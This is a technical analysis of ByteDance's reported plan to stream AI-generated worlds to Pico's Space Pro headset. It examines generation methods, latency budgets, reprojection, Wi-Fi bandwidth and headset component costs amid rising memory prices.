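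Speed has been a problem for both approaches. *S^2VG* (2025) reports 70 minutes of processing on a single consumer graphics card for a grid of 16 by 16 frames, covering different moments and viewpoints. *StereoPilot* (2025), published four months later, reports 11 seconds to convert a flat video of 81 frames. The two times are hard to compare because the tasks differ, and probably the hardware does too. *StereoPilot* produces the second view alone at 7.4 frames per second, well below the 20 in Bloomberg's report.

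### Building a scene that the headset can draw

AI can also generate the scene itself as a three-dimensional object, which the headset draws as it would any other game. The two eyes' views then match automatically, and the viewer can walk around. The scene may be made of meshes, which are the surfaces of small triangles that game engines use, or of Gaussian splats, which are soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, size and colour. Many thousands of splats together can look like a photograph from any nearby viewpoint.

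ByteDance has published research on both. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, describe a model that recovers geometry from any number of ordinary pictures, including the frames of a video. For each pixel the model estimates a ray, which starts at the camera and points towards whatever the pixel shows, and a depth along that ray. The position of the surface is then

position = camera position + depth × ray direction.

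Points computed in this way from different pictures lie in the same space, so software can merge them into one scene. An additional output stage lets the model produce a splat for each pixel. In the researchers' tests, the model was on average 35.7 percent more accurate than VGGT, the previous leader, at locating the cameras, and 23.6 percent more accurate at recovering geometry. But it can't recover a surface that none of the pictures shows, so a viewer who walked behind the sofa might find nothing there.

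*Seed3D 2.0* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces meshes. It generates an object's rough shape from a picture, sharpens the edges and fine detail, and adds colour and material. To make a whole room from a text description, the system uses a language model to plan the layout and describe each object, then generates the objects one by one and puts them in place. It can also divide a cupboard into its parts and work out how the door moves. To estimate how far the door opens, it generates a short video of the door opening and fits the hinge to that motion.

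Sixty people with a background in 3D modelling compared objects from Seed3D 2.0 with those from five commercial models. They preferred Seed3D 2.0 in 69.0 to 89.9 percent of comparisons. When they judged shape alone, they preferred it to Tencent's Hunyuan3D-3.1 in only 55.2 percent. These results are for single objects, and the paper gives no comparable figures for rooms.

In his interview with Li, Guo Tao also called ByteDance's groundwork in three-dimensional algorithms relatively weak. Both papers are evidence against that view, although neither addresses his point about the lack of data on physical interaction.

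Some content for the Space Pro already takes this form. According to 智东西, users can generate 3D models, small games, immersive scenes and video from a sentence. 辛 describes concerts that viewers can walk into, reconstructed from splats that change over time, and a splat reconstruction of the ruins of Beijing's Old Summer Palace. Neither source names the model that turns sentences into scenes, so it is unclear whether it is Seed3D.

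Explicit scenes have two drawbacks for the plan in Bloomberg's report. The headset needs a capable graphics chip to draw them, unless a server draws them and streams the result, as in cloud gaming. They are also static by default, so a flickering fire or a moving crowd needs its own animation or physical simulation, whereas a video model can produce either as easily as a wall. ByteDance could combine the methods by generating a video tour of a place and turning it into splats with Depth Anything 3, but it has not said that it does so.

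### What Seedance Space produces

Seedance Space generates 180-degree stereoscopic video, with a separate picture for each eye. According to 凤凰网科技, a user picks a template, describes the characters, setting and plot aloud, and receives a video. The viewer can look around the scene but can't walk through it. No account of the launch describes the scene changing in response to the viewer. ByteDance hasn't said whether the model generates both views together or derives one from the other.

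*ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset* (Lignel, 2026) reports that Pico advertises "16K-class" sharpness at the centre of the picture and attributes it to a projection called FW-EAC. A projection is a rule for fitting a curved view into a rectangular frame, as a map fits the globe onto paper. The usual projection for VR180 gives every degree of longitude the same width, which wastes pixels near the top and bottom, where the lines of longitude converge. FW stands for "forward-weighted", and EAC is probably the equi-angular cubemap, an established format that spreads pixels more evenly. The forward weighting then shifts pixels from the edges to the centre.

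Lignel writes that this puts the detail where the viewer is looking. But a finished video can only concentrate detail in one fixed direction, presumably straight ahead, so someone who turns to look at the edge of the scene would see a less sharp picture.

Pico appears to use "16K-class" to mean that the centre of the video is about as sharp as the headset can show, whereas "16K" normally describes a picture about 15,400 pixels wide. The number seems to come from the sharpness at the centre of the Space Pro's displays, which 辛 gives as 45 pixels per degree. A full circle at that density would be 45 × 360 = 16,200 pixels around. The video covers only half a circle, so it would be 8,100 pixels wide even if it were equally sharp everywhere, and the forward weighting makes it narrower still.

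By the same arithmetic, existing camera footage is 16K-class too. The fisheye pictures in Lu's collection have 44.6 pixels per degree at the centre, or 16,056 around a full circle. Matching a professional camera would be impressive for generated video, but the number of pixels doesn't show how much real detail they contain. A model can generate a much smaller picture and enlarge it, as in *EPIC*, and ByteDance hasn't published the resolution at which Seedance Space generates.

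Lignel notes that ByteDance has also not published a technical report, a maximum clip length or a frame rate, or said whether Seedance Space runs on the headset, its compute unit or a server. Pico's developer page describes the displays and the software for drawing 3D apps, but doesn't mention Seedance Space. A server is by far the most likely place, because ByteDance's AAPT model needed a whole data-centre processor to generate a small flat picture in real time, and the Space Pro's compute unit has 16 gigabytes of memory, which the operating system and apps share. Seedance Space probably makes short clips, since Seedance 2.5 makes clips of up to 30 seconds and the professional version of Pico's software has tools for joining several clips.

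### The number of pixels

An interactive world can't take minutes to generate, as a finished video can, so the size of the picture matters much more. At 40 pixels per degree, a view of 180 by 180 degrees in the usual VR180 projection measures 7,200 by 7,200 pixels, or about 52 million for each eye. Genie 3 generates 720p frames, which have 0.9 million pixels.

| Picture for one eye | Million pixels | Compared with 720p |
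|---|---|---|
| 720p frame | 0.9 | 1 |
| One display of the Space Pro | 13.6 | 15 |
| 180° view at 40 pixels per degree, evenly spread | 33.0 | 36 |
| 180° view at 40 pixels per degree, usual projection | 51.8 | 56 |

The full view for both eyes has more than 110 times as many pixels as a 720p frame. At 20 frames per second, that is about two billion pixels a second.

A server doesn't have to send the whole scene, because the viewer sees only part of it at a time. The Space Pro's field of view is 105 degrees wide, and each of its displays has 3,840 by 3,552 pixels. Sending only the visible part would cut the load to about 15 times the pixels of a 720p frame for each eye, plus a margin around the edges to cover head turns before the next frame arrives.

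Eye tracking could reduce it much further, since people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. The Space Pro already uses this when it draws its own scenes and when it receives games from a PC. Suppose a server sent a sharp patch of 20 by 20 degrees at 45 pixels per degree, and the rest of a view of 105 by 100 degrees at 10 pixels per degree. Each eye would need about 1.8 million pixels, only as many as two 720p frames, so the number of pixels alone doesn't rule out the plan. But a generative model would have to produce pictures of uneven sharpness and keep the scene consistent as it added detail to coarse areas the viewer looked at. Eye-tracking data would also have to reach the server very quickly. ByteDance has not shown a world model that works this way.

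### Converting flat films on the headset

The Space Pro can also add depth to existing films without using a server. 辛 reports that users can convert flat video to 3D as they watch, without preparing or uploading the file. Pico's video-making app has a separate feature that turns classic films into immersive scenes.

Pico hasn't explained the method. Estimating depth and shifting pixels would be the obvious choice, and it suits films well. The film stays on a virtual screen, so the device doesn't have to generate anything beyond the edges of the frame. It can also keep the shifts small, which leaves only narrow holes to fill. But a film has 24 frames per second, more than three times the rate that *StereoPilot* reports, so Pico must be using a much lighter technique, which may produce a rougher result. Neither 辛 nor 智东西 gives any measurement of its quality.

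The same technique could help with generated worlds. A server could generate only the left-eye view and send it with a depth map, and the headset could use both to work out the right-eye view. That would nearly halve the pixels the server has to generate. It could also provide a little parallax when the viewer leans, until the movement uncovers something the left view doesn't show. But the headset would need enough processing power to redraw one eye's view for every frame, so the headset couldn't be quite as simple as Bloomberg's report suggests.

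## The delay between the server and the eye

Even if a ByteDance server can generate a view of a world for each eye, each picture takes time to reach the headset, and meanwhile the wearer's head moves away from the position the picture was made for. Motion-to-photon latency is the delay between a head movement and the matching change in the light from the display. In an ordinary headset, all the hardware that contributes to this delay is worn on the head or carried in a pocket, but Bloomberg's sources describe a system that also depends on a data centre.

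### One head movement through the loop

When the wearer turns to look at a door, the headset detects the turn and sends the new head position to the server. *EyeNexus* (Wu, Alhilal and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming system for virtual-reality games in which the headset sends this data 200 times a second, so a movement waits at most 5 milliseconds to be sent. The upload is very quick because the message is small. *Immersive Volumetric Video Playback* (2026) reports an upload time of 0.1 milliseconds from a headset to a 5G base station, in a system where drawing a frame took 154 milliseconds and sending it back took 105.

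The data then travels to the data centre. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 1 millisecond when the data centre is 100 kilometres away and 10 milliseconds when it is 1,000 kilometres away. Real routes are longer than a straight line, and every router adds a little delay.

After the model generates a frame, the server has to compress it, since raw video is far too large for a wireless link. In Wu and colleagues' tests, encoding took 5 milliseconds on the server and decoding took 4 on the headset. When the researchers turned off a step that shrinks the edges of the picture, encoding rose to 9 milliseconds, decoding to 8, and network time from 11 to 17. In *Towards Reliable Cloud VR over Wi-Fi 7*, Sanz, Wilhelmi and Bellalta (2026) simulated a server close to the Wi-Fi router and found a network round trip of about 5 milliseconds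 with one or two users. Finally, the headset corrects the frame for the latest head position and shows it at the next refresh, which at 90 Hz is up to 11 milliseconds away.

If Bloomberg's 50 milliseconds covers only generation, the stages add up as follows.

| Stage | Shortest (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0 | 5 |
| Wireless upload | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fibre to the data centre and back | 1 | 10 |
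| Generation | 50 | 50 |
| Encoding | 5 | 9 |
| Wireless download | 5 | 17 |
| Decoding | 4 | 8 |
| Correction and display | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 65 | 110 |

The lower total is optimistic, because frames also wait between stages. In Sanz and colleagues' simulation, drawing, encoding and decoding took about 5 milliseconds each, as did the network round trip. Yet 39 to 47 milliseconds passed between reading a single user's head position and displaying the frame drawn for it. Replacing the 5 milliseconds of drawing with 50 of generation gives a delay of 84 to 92 milliseconds, before adding any for the distance to a data centre.

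A model that generates 20 frames per second takes in a new head position only every 50 milliseconds. A movement that just misses the start of one frame isn't registered until the next, which can bring the full delay to 160 milliseconds.

The 50 milliseconds probably covers generation alone. The other stages take 15 to 60 milliseconds, so the whole loop would take roughly 65 to 110. If the 50 milliseconds covered the whole loop, generation would have at most 35 milliseconds and possibly none. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 69 milliseconds for their whole loop over a university's Wi-Fi, with a game engine drawing the scene on a fast PC nearby. ByteDance would have to beat that with a much heavier model in a more distant building.

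Published systems that generate their pictures are slower still. *Generated Reality* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to ByteDance's reported plan, which was built at Stanford. A Meta Quest 3 sends the positions of the wearer's head and hands to a server with one H100 GPU, which generates a matching video and streams it back. The system ran at 11 frames per second, and its latency was 1.4 seconds, mostly because the model generates 12 frames at a time.

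*ShowNow* (Song, Fang and Shou, 2026) reduced the median delay between a key press and the display from 620 to 208 milliseconds, mainly by generating 4 frames at a time instead of 12. The system also prepares a continuation in advance for each of eight possible key presses. That would be harder for head movements, which can go in any direction and at any speed.

*Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest result, 112 milliseconds from key press to display on a graphics card in the player's own computer. At its fastest setting, the model generates 83 frames per second in groups of four, or one group every 48 milliseconds. Generation in about 50 milliseconds is therefore realistic, at least at 480p and with a game engine supplying a rough version of the scene for the model to paint over, but the total delay from key press to display was more than twice as long,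 even without a network.

### How much delay people notice

For years, engineers have aimed for a motion-to-photon latency of at most about 20 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues treat this figure as the limit below which people can't perceive the delay. Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* that such limits are hard to check on ordinary headsets, which have delays of their own and hide them with software. Results from earlier experiments vary widely. A 1999 experiment with a very fast laboratory display found thresholds of 5 to 25 milliseconds among 12 people. A 2001 study found thresholds of 180 to 320 milliseconds, on top of the 120 milliseconds that its equipment already added.

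Penner and colleagues, who work at Meta, therefore built equipment that let them set the delay. In one experiment, 30 people turned their heads from side to side while biting on a bar that held their eyes in a known position. They wore shutter glasses to view a three-dimensional scene on a large television. The television had a delay of 26 milliseconds, which the software cancelled by predicting each head turn. Participants saw every scene twice, once with added delay and once without, and chose the steadier version. The researchers defined the threshold as the delay at which a person chose correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

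When participants saw only a virtual city, the average threshold was 33.6 ± 17.1 milliseconds. That average excludes five of the 30 people, who couldn't reliably tell the difference even at 60 milliseconds, so the true average is higher. When participants saw virtual balls hovering over real posts, the threshold dropped to 2.8 ± 2.4 milliseconds, because the posts gave them something steady to compare the balls with.

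A fully generated world that hides the room would thus be much easier for ByteDance than a generated character standing in the wearer's real room. But a loop of 65 to 110 milliseconds is two to three times the average threshold even for the easier case.

People can notice a delay without minding it. Penner and colleagues also built a headset that shows the real room through cameras with a delay of only 2 milliseconds. The same 30 people wore it to catch balls from a machine at delays of 2, 14.3, 23 and 29 milliseconds, then ranked the delays. They clearly preferred the two shorter delays to the two longer ones but had no preference within either pair, so the limit for comfort in this task lies somewhere between 14.3 and 23 milliseconds. People who could detect very short delays in the first experiment did not rank the long ones any lower. An earlier group of 27 caught fewer balls, made more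 mistakes in a pencil maze and reacted more slowly at 29 milliseconds than at 2. The limit may be looser for looking around a virtual landscape, because catching a ball is demanding and a camera view also delays the sight of the wearer's own hands.

People tolerate much more delay in the response to their hands or voice than in the response to head movement. In *HaptoFlow* (2026), headset users noticed a mismatch between a vibration and the picture at about 130 milliseconds when the vibration started and 108 when it stopped. Xie and colleagues' system had a latency of 1.4 seconds, yet its 11 participants managed tasks such as pushing a button or opening a jar 71 percent of the time when the model followed their hands. They rated their sense of control at only 4.2 out of 7, but the system was usable. A loop of 65 to 110 milliseconds would be acceptable for opening a door in a generated world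 and quick for a spoken request, but much too slow for head movement.

### Correcting the picture on the headset

A head turning at 100 degrees per second, as in a quick glance to the side, moves 5 degrees in 50 milliseconds. At the Space Pro's 40 pixels per degree, a delay that long would put the picture 200 pixels out of place. A loop of 65 to 110 milliseconds would put it 260 to 440 pixels out. The whole room would seem to swing along with the wearer's head, then slide back when the head stopped.

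Headsets avoid most of this with reprojection, which shifts a finished frame to match the latest head position. *Evaluating Wi-Fi Performance for VR Streaming* (2026) lists it among the features of ALVR, the open-source streaming software on which Wu and colleagues built their system. The server labels each frame with the head position for which it made the frame. Just before every refresh, the headset reads its sensors again and works out how far the head has turned since then. To fill each pixel of the display, it looks up the right place in the old frame:

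direction in the old frame = R × direction in the current view,

where R is the rotation between the two head positions. The formula doesn't include the distance to anything in the scene. If an eye turns without changing its position, the same object still lies in every direction, so the headset can make the correction without knowing what the picture shows.

For rotation, only the delay inside the headset remains. If that is 10 milliseconds, the error for the quick glance is 1 degree, or 40 pixels, and prediction reduces it further. *Measuring motion-to-photon latency for sensorimotor experiments with virtual reality systems* reports tests of the hand controllers of four PC headsets. The delay was 21 to 42 milliseconds at the start of a movement but fell to 2 to 13 milliseconds once the software had tracked enough of the movement to predict the rest.

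Predicting head motion can't replace reprojection over the full length of a cloud loop. If the software assumes the head will keep its present speed, but the head is speeding up or slowing down at a rate a, the prediction is wrong by ½at² after a time t. A head that goes from rest to 100 degrees per second in a fifth of a second accelerates at 500 degrees per second squared. The error is then 0.1 degrees for a prediction 20 milliseconds ahead and 2.5 degrees for one 100 milliseconds ahead. The server can use such a prediction to generate roughly the right view, and the headset has to correct the remaining error.

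Reprojection also needs extra image beyond the edges of the view. If a frame is up to 160 milliseconds old when the next one replaces it, a head turning at 100 degrees per second can move 16 degrees in that time. To cover a turn in either direction, the server would have to generate an image about 30 percent wider than the Space Pro's 105-degree view. Covering an occasional late frame would require an even wider margin.

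The finished videos from Seedance Space don't have this problem. They span 180 degrees, about 37 more on either side than the headset shows at once, and the headset can select the visible part by itself. The distance to ByteDance's servers therefore doesn't affect how quickly the view follows a turning head.

#### Where the correction fails

When the wearer moves sideways, nearby objects should shift more in the picture than distant ones. Someone walking at one metre per second covers 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. In that time, an object one metre away should shift by 2.9 degrees, or about 115 pixels, while an object ten metres away should shift by about 11 pixels. Moving the whole picture by a single amount will put at least one of them in the wrong place.

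Even turning the head moves the eyes sideways, because the neck is behind them. If the eyes are 10 centimetres in front of the axis the head turns on, a turn of 5 degrees carries them nearly a centimetre to the side. This hardly affects the image of a distant mountain, but it shifts a cup half a metre away by about 40 pixels.

If the server sent a depth map with each frame, the headset could shift near and far objects by different amounts, but it would still have no image of surfaces the server never drew. In the walking example, the object one metre away uncovers a strip of background about 100 pixels wide. The headset can stretch the neighbouring pixels across the gap or guess what belongs there, but both tend to leave a smear around near objects when the wearer moves. The server could send some of the hidden background in advance, but it would have to generate more imagery.

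Reprojection corrects for the wearer's head movement but leaves moving objects where they were when the server made the frame. If a ball two metres away crosses the view at five metres per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts it 25 centimetres behind its correct position, which is about 7 degrees or 285 pixels. A generated hand that is supposed to follow the wearer's real one would lag in the same way. These errors would be small in slow scenes viewed from a chair, such as a landscape or a conversation with a generated character, but they would make a generated game of table tennis almost impossible.

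### Twenty frames a second on a 90 Hz display

At the reported 20 frames per second, each generated frame has to last an average of 4.5 refreshes of the Space Pro's displays, so the headset would show one frame four times and the next five times.

Reprojection lets the headset adjust each repeated frame to the latest head position, so the view of a still room would update at the full 90 Hz as the head turns. Moving objects would still change position only 20 times a second. A bird crossing the view at 30 degrees per second would jump 1.5 degrees, or 60 pixels, from one generated frame to the next. When the wearer's eyes follow the bird smoothly while the display repeats it in the same place, the repeated images fall on different parts of the retina, and the wearer may see several faint copies of the bird.

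Frame interpolation would smooth the movement by computing extra frames between the generated ones. But the headset can't compute a frame between two others until the second has arrived, so it has to hold back the first for the 50 milliseconds between them, plus the computation time. The 50 milliseconds alone would lengthen a loop of 65 to 110 milliseconds to between 115 and 160.

The extra 50 milliseconds would delay moving objects and the results of the wearer's actions. It wouldn't slow the view's response to a turning head, where people tolerate delay less, because the headset can still apply reprojection to the interpolated frames. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a film-like story but not for a fast game.

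Extrapolation avoids the wait by continuing the movement of objects between the last two frames. This works for a bird in steady flight but goes wrong when an object changes direction or comes out from behind another. The software then has to correct the object's position when the next generated frame arrives.

ByteDance could also generate more frames. Matrix-Game 4.0 already generates close to 90 per second, but at 480 by 864 pixels and for one eye. A higher frame rate would take processing power that ByteDance also needs for a second view and a sharper picture.

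### Bandwidth and eye tracking

The Space Pro's two displays have 27 million pixels in total. At 90 frames per second and 10 bits for each of the three colours, the raw video would take about 74 gigabits per second. The optical cable between the headset and its compute unit can carry 100 gigabits per second, according to 辛, but a home wireless network is too slow for the raw video. Sanz and colleagues assumed a compressed stream of 100 megabits per second, which is about a seven-hundredth of the raw rate for the Space Pro's displays.

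Modern Wi-Fi can carry a stream of 100 megabits per second, and *Pico unveils the Space Pro* (Skarredghost, 2026) lists Wi-Fi 6E and 7 among the headset's connections. A model that generates 20 frames per second might need less. If its frames were the size of those in Sanz and colleagues' simulation, the stream would take only 22 megabits per second, but each frame would probably be larger because the image changes more between frames that are further apart.

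Sharing the network causes more trouble than the amount of data does. In the simulation, the headsets and the router had to take turns on the same channel. With four users on one Wi-Fi band, the average delay from head position to display rose to 77 milliseconds, and the server drew 43 percent of frames without fresh tracking data. Wi-Fi 7 can use two bands at once, which brought the delay back down to 46 milliseconds and the share of frames drawn without fresh data to about 1 percent.

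Neighbours' wireless networks can also add delay. With two users on one band, the network round trip rose from about 5 to nearly 50 milliseconds when other networks blocked 40 percent of attempts to send. Sanz and colleagues kept it below 10 milliseconds by using both bands and having the router collect tracking data in the same turn as it sent video. These results come from simulations of a single room. They suggest that one headset near a good router would work well, but that a customer in a crowded apartment building might have a much worse experience of ByteDance's service.

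Wu and colleagues used eye tracking in two ways to reduce the load on the network. Their server first shrank the outer parts of each finished frame, which by their formula left about 31 percent of the pixels. It then compressed the remaining pixels more heavily the further they were from the wearer's gaze. Without this second step, the time on the network rose from 11 to 42 milliseconds.

The researchers tested the system with a Meta Quest Pro and a PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090. Over Wi-Fi, the whole loop took between 52 and 98 milliseconds, excluding the fastest and slowest 1 percent of results. When they reproduced the changing speed of a real 5G network, the average stayed at 69 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 percent of frames took longer than 179. ALVR, which doesn't follow the wearer's gaze, averaged 98 milliseconds on the same network, and its slowest 1 percent took longer than 265.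 The test apparently didn't reproduce the distance to a remote data centre, so a real service would be somewhat slower.

Higher resolution also increased the average delay over Wi-Fi, from 69 milliseconds at 3,712 by 2,016 pixels for both eyes together to 87 milliseconds at 5,184 by 2,848. The larger picture still has only about half as many pixels as the Space Pro's displays. But most of the extra time came from the test headset's processor, and the Space Pro has a much faster one.

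Wu and colleagues report that their system eliminated motion sickness in a user study. This is encouraging for ByteDance, because the system's loop took about as long as the most optimistic estimate of the total delay for a generated world. But a game engine drew their game at 72 frames per second. A generated world at 20 frames per second would leave far more for the headset to correct.

Eye tracking would also be less effective with a generative model. Wu and colleagues' server compresses each frame after drawing it, so it can use a very recent reading of the wearer's gaze. This saves bandwidth but doesn't reduce the work of drawing. To reduce the work of generation, the model would need the gaze reading before it starts the frame, so the reading would be at least 50 milliseconds older by the time the picture arrived. Eyes jump from one point to another several times a second. After each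 jump, the wearer would be looking at a coarse part of the picture until the server sent a frame with the detail in the right place.

### What has to stay on the headset

The latency budget allows ByteDance to generate the world, process speech and run a game's rules in a data centre. Tracking, reprojection and decoding have to stay with the wearer. Tracking and reprojection belong together because the headset needs a fresh head position for each of its 90 refreshes a second. The wireless link can carry only compressed video, which has to be decoded after it arrives.

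The fourth is passthrough, the headset's live camera view of the room. Sending that view through a server would take 15 to 60 milliseconds even if the server did no processing, and people catching balls in a study by Penner and colleagues already preferred a delay of 14.3 milliseconds to one of 23. The view could also freeze if the connection dropped while the wearer was walking towards a table.

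Pico's Luna chip does much of this work in the Space Pro. 辛 describes five kinds of specialised circuits on the chip, for perception, mapping, pixels, tone and imaging, which let tracking and passthrough run without waiting for the main processor to draw a game. Luna sits in the compute unit with that processor, but the cable adds less than 10 microseconds of delay.

Pico gives a latency of 10 milliseconds, which 辛 calls the end-to-end latency of the whole system and 智东西 calls the operating latency. Neither specifies where the measurement starts and ends, but earlier coverage suggests it is most likely the time from light entering a camera to the matching light leaving the display. In March, UploadVR reported about 12 milliseconds for the chip that handles computer vision and image processing. heise's *Pico announces spatial operating system and premium VR headset* connects that figure with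 sensor data and passthrough, and notes that Apple gives the same 12 milliseconds for the Vision Pro, which also has a separate chip for the job.

If so, 10 milliseconds is hard to achieve. Penner and colleagues explain that a conventional passthrough system collects a whole camera frame, processes it and then sends a whole frame to the display. Collecting and sending each take at least one frame time, for a total of at least 22 milliseconds at 90 Hz. To reach 10, Pico probably passes the picture along in strips as the camera reads it, or runs the cameras faster than the displays. 智东西's reporter tried the headset after the launch and found the delay almost imperceptible.

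The figure covers the cameras, Luna, the cable and the displays, but no server, wireless network or generative model, so it neither supports nor contradicts Bloomberg's 50 milliseconds. If ByteDance streamed a generated world to the Space Pro, the local system could keep that world steady as the wearer's head turned. But a door the wearer pushed would open only after the command reached the server and a new frame came back.

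## What cloud generation could save on the headset

Much of a headset's hardware has to stay with the wearer, so cloud generation would let ByteDance save mainly on the processor that draws the scene, on memory and storage, and to some extent on the battery. In a headset like Meta's Quest 3, a cheaper processor and half the memory would save roughly 15 to 19 percent of the retail price at 2026 memory prices. In one like the Space Pro, the same changes would save about 9 percent, because other parts account for most of the cost.

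### What the parts cost

Headset makers don't publish their bills of materials (the total cost of a device's components, before assembly, development, tax and margin), so research firms estimate them. Wellsenn XR, a Chinese start-up that studies the headset supply chain, estimated them for the Quest 3 and Apple's Vision Pro. UploadVR's *Meta Quest 3 & Apple Vision Pro Production Costs Estimated* gives the figures, which date from late 2023, before the Vision Pro went on sale.

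| Part | Quest 3 | Vision Pro | Could a server take over its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two displays | $80 | $700 | No |
| Lenses | $50 | $240 | No |
| Main processor | $90 | $120 | Much of it |
| Separate chip for the cameras | none | $60 | No |
| Memory, storage and other chips | $61 | $106 | Some of it |
| Cameras and sensors | $41.50 | in "other parts" | No |
| Controllers | $33 | none | No |
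| Frame and shell | $16 | $132 | No |
| Battery and other parts | about $28 | over $210 | A little of the battery's |
| Assembly | about $30 | $130 | No |
| Total | $430 | over $1,700 | |

The amounts for other chips, and for the battery and other parts, are the remainders after subtracting the listed parts from Wellsenn's totals. UploadVR warns that the Apple estimates could be far off because Apple is secretive and has complicated long-term contracts with its suppliers.

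Estimates of what the displays cost can be far off. The research firm Omdia put the Vision Pro's components at $1,542 in early 2024, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's how much it costs Apple to make the $3,500 Vision Pro*. That total is close to Wellsenn's, but Omdia priced each main display at $228 and Wellsenn at $350. The two estimates were made only a few months apart, so the difference probably reflects how little outsiders know about Apple's contract with Sony, which makes these displays. Omdia attributed 35 percent of the component cost to displays, including the outward-facing one on the front, according to Display Daily's *Apple's Vision Pro Priced High by Dual Display Setup*.

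Prices for the Vision Pro's cameras are harder to find. Before the headset's launch, the Chinese firm Minsheng estimated that its 14 cameras would cost $160 in total, according to TechPowerUp. That would be about a tenth of the component cost, and more than the main processor costs in Wellsenn's breakdown.

The newest estimate is for the Quest 3S, a cheaper Meta headset with the same processor as the Quest 3. TechInsights' *Meta Quest 3s Teardown* (2025) found that the processor made up nearly 27 percent of the component cost and the display less than 7 percent. The display is a single LCD panel shared by both eyes. The headset cost about 80 percent less to build than a Vision Pro. If TechInsights' figure for the Vision Pro was near Omdia's, the Quest 3S cost about $310 to build and its processor about $83, which is close to Wellsenn's $90.

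These estimates all predate the sharp rise in memory prices. The displays, however, may have become cheaper since then. UploadVR wrote in 2023 that production of such sharp micro-OLED displays, which manufacturers build directly on silicon, was only beginning, and prices often fall as production grows. No newer estimate of their cost seems to be public.

### Which parts a server could replace

If a data centre draws the scene, the headset can use a chip with a much smaller graphics section, but the headset still has to handle decoding, reprojection and the camera data. In the Vision Pro, a separate chip, the R1, handles the cameras, and a server couldn't replace it.

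A headset that only plays a stream also needs less memory, because it doesn't have to hold the shapes and surfaces of a whole game. It needs less storage too if it has no games to install. Its operating system, tracking software and map of the room still use memory, so halving it is more plausible than removing nearly all of it.

Savings on the battery are less certain, and a battery is a small part of a headset's cost anyway. Skarredghost reports that the Space Pro has a 54 watt-hour battery and typically runs for 2 to 2.5 hours, so the headset and compute unit together use 22 to 27 watts. Pico hasn't said how much of this goes to drawing scenes. Streaming would reduce that part, but the wireless receiver and video decoder would have to run constantly, and the displays and cameras would use as much power as before.

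Cloud generation could save proportionally more on a cheap headset than on an expensive one. Even if a server could replace every chip in the Quest 3, including memory and storage, the saving would be $151, or 35 percent of what Meta spent on parts and assembly. For the Vision Pro, excluding the R1 chip, the most it could save is $226, or 13 percent. Wellsenn estimates that the Vision Pro's displays and lenses alone cost $940, over half the total.

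ByteDance might also save on displays, because the generated picture is coarse. The Quest 3S has about 3.5 million pixels for each eye, four times as many as one of Genie 3's 720p frames. Until servers can generate much sharper worlds, the Space Pro's 13.6 million pixels would do little to improve how those worlds look. Replacing the Vision Pro's displays and lenses with the Quest 3's would save $810 at Wellsenn's prices. But any manufacturer can already do that without a cloud model, and everything else the wearer views, such as films and text, would look coarser.

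### The rise in memory prices

AI data centres use the same kinds of working memory and storage chips as phones and headsets, and have made both scarce. Long-term contracts and existing AI orders take up about half of the available production capacity, according to a forecast published on December 2 by the market researcher IDC and summarised in 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects a further rise of 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. The average is rising partly because manufacturers are selling fewer cheap models, so it overstates the increase for any particular phone. But the loss of cheap models is a warning for anyone planning a cheap headset. IDC now expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million low-priced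 phones in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

Headset makers are already paying more. In February, IDC (2026) listed headsets among the products the shortage would affect. That month, Valve said it had to revise the price and release date of its Steam Frame headset, as Road to VR's *Meta is Raising Quest 3 and Quest 3S Prices* reports. On April 19, Meta raised its prices and blamed the cost of components, "specifically memory chips". The Quest 3 went up by $100 and both versions of the Quest 3S by $50, according to PC Gamer's *Meta is raising the price of the Quest 3 and Quest 3S*. All of these headsets have 8 gigabytes of memory.

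Published prices for the chips themselves are mostly for Apple's phones. Before the surge, Apple paid $39 for 12 gigabytes of memory ($3.25 per gigabyte) and $13 for 256 gigabytes of storage, according to a TechInsights analyst cited by Wccftech. By early spring 2026, the contract price of memory was around $10 per gigabyte, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, also cited by Wccftech. In August, TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026) put the increase since the beginning of 2025 at five- to sevenfold, which would mean $16 to $23 per gigabyte if the starting price was $3.25.

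TrendForce also estimated that memory and storage had grown from around 10 percent of an iPhone Pro's component cost to about 34 percent within a year, while the total rose by 38 percent. Memory and storage account for nearly all of that increase. In 2023, a headset designer looking for savings would have started with the displays and the processor, but in 2026 cutting memory can save more than changing the processor.

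How long memory prices stay high matters because ByteDance would presumably need a year or more to develop a new headset. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026), published in August, forecast that memory prices would keep rising until at least 2028. In December, IDC forecast that supply would ease in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026) reports the same outlook for PCs. According to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), TrendForce was a little more optimistic, forecasting on November 27 that contract prices would begin to fall in the first quarter of 2028. A headset released in 2027 would therefore benefit fully from needing less memory, but one released in 2029 might benefit much less.

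Cloud generation still needs memory in the servers, which competes with headset memory for the same factory capacity. PC Gamer pointed out that Meta's spending on AI data centres had helped to raise the price of the memory in its headsets. ByteDance would be in much the same position, but it could share a server among people who play at different times of day, whereas a headset's memory sits idle whenever its owner takes it off.

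### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer rebuilt the Quest 3 as a headset for streamed worlds, replacing the $90 processor with a $40 one, reducing the memory from 8 to 4 gigabytes, and keeping everything else the same. The $40 price is based on the assumption that a chip with little graphics power could cost less than half as much as the current one. No supplier has quoted that price for a suitable chip.

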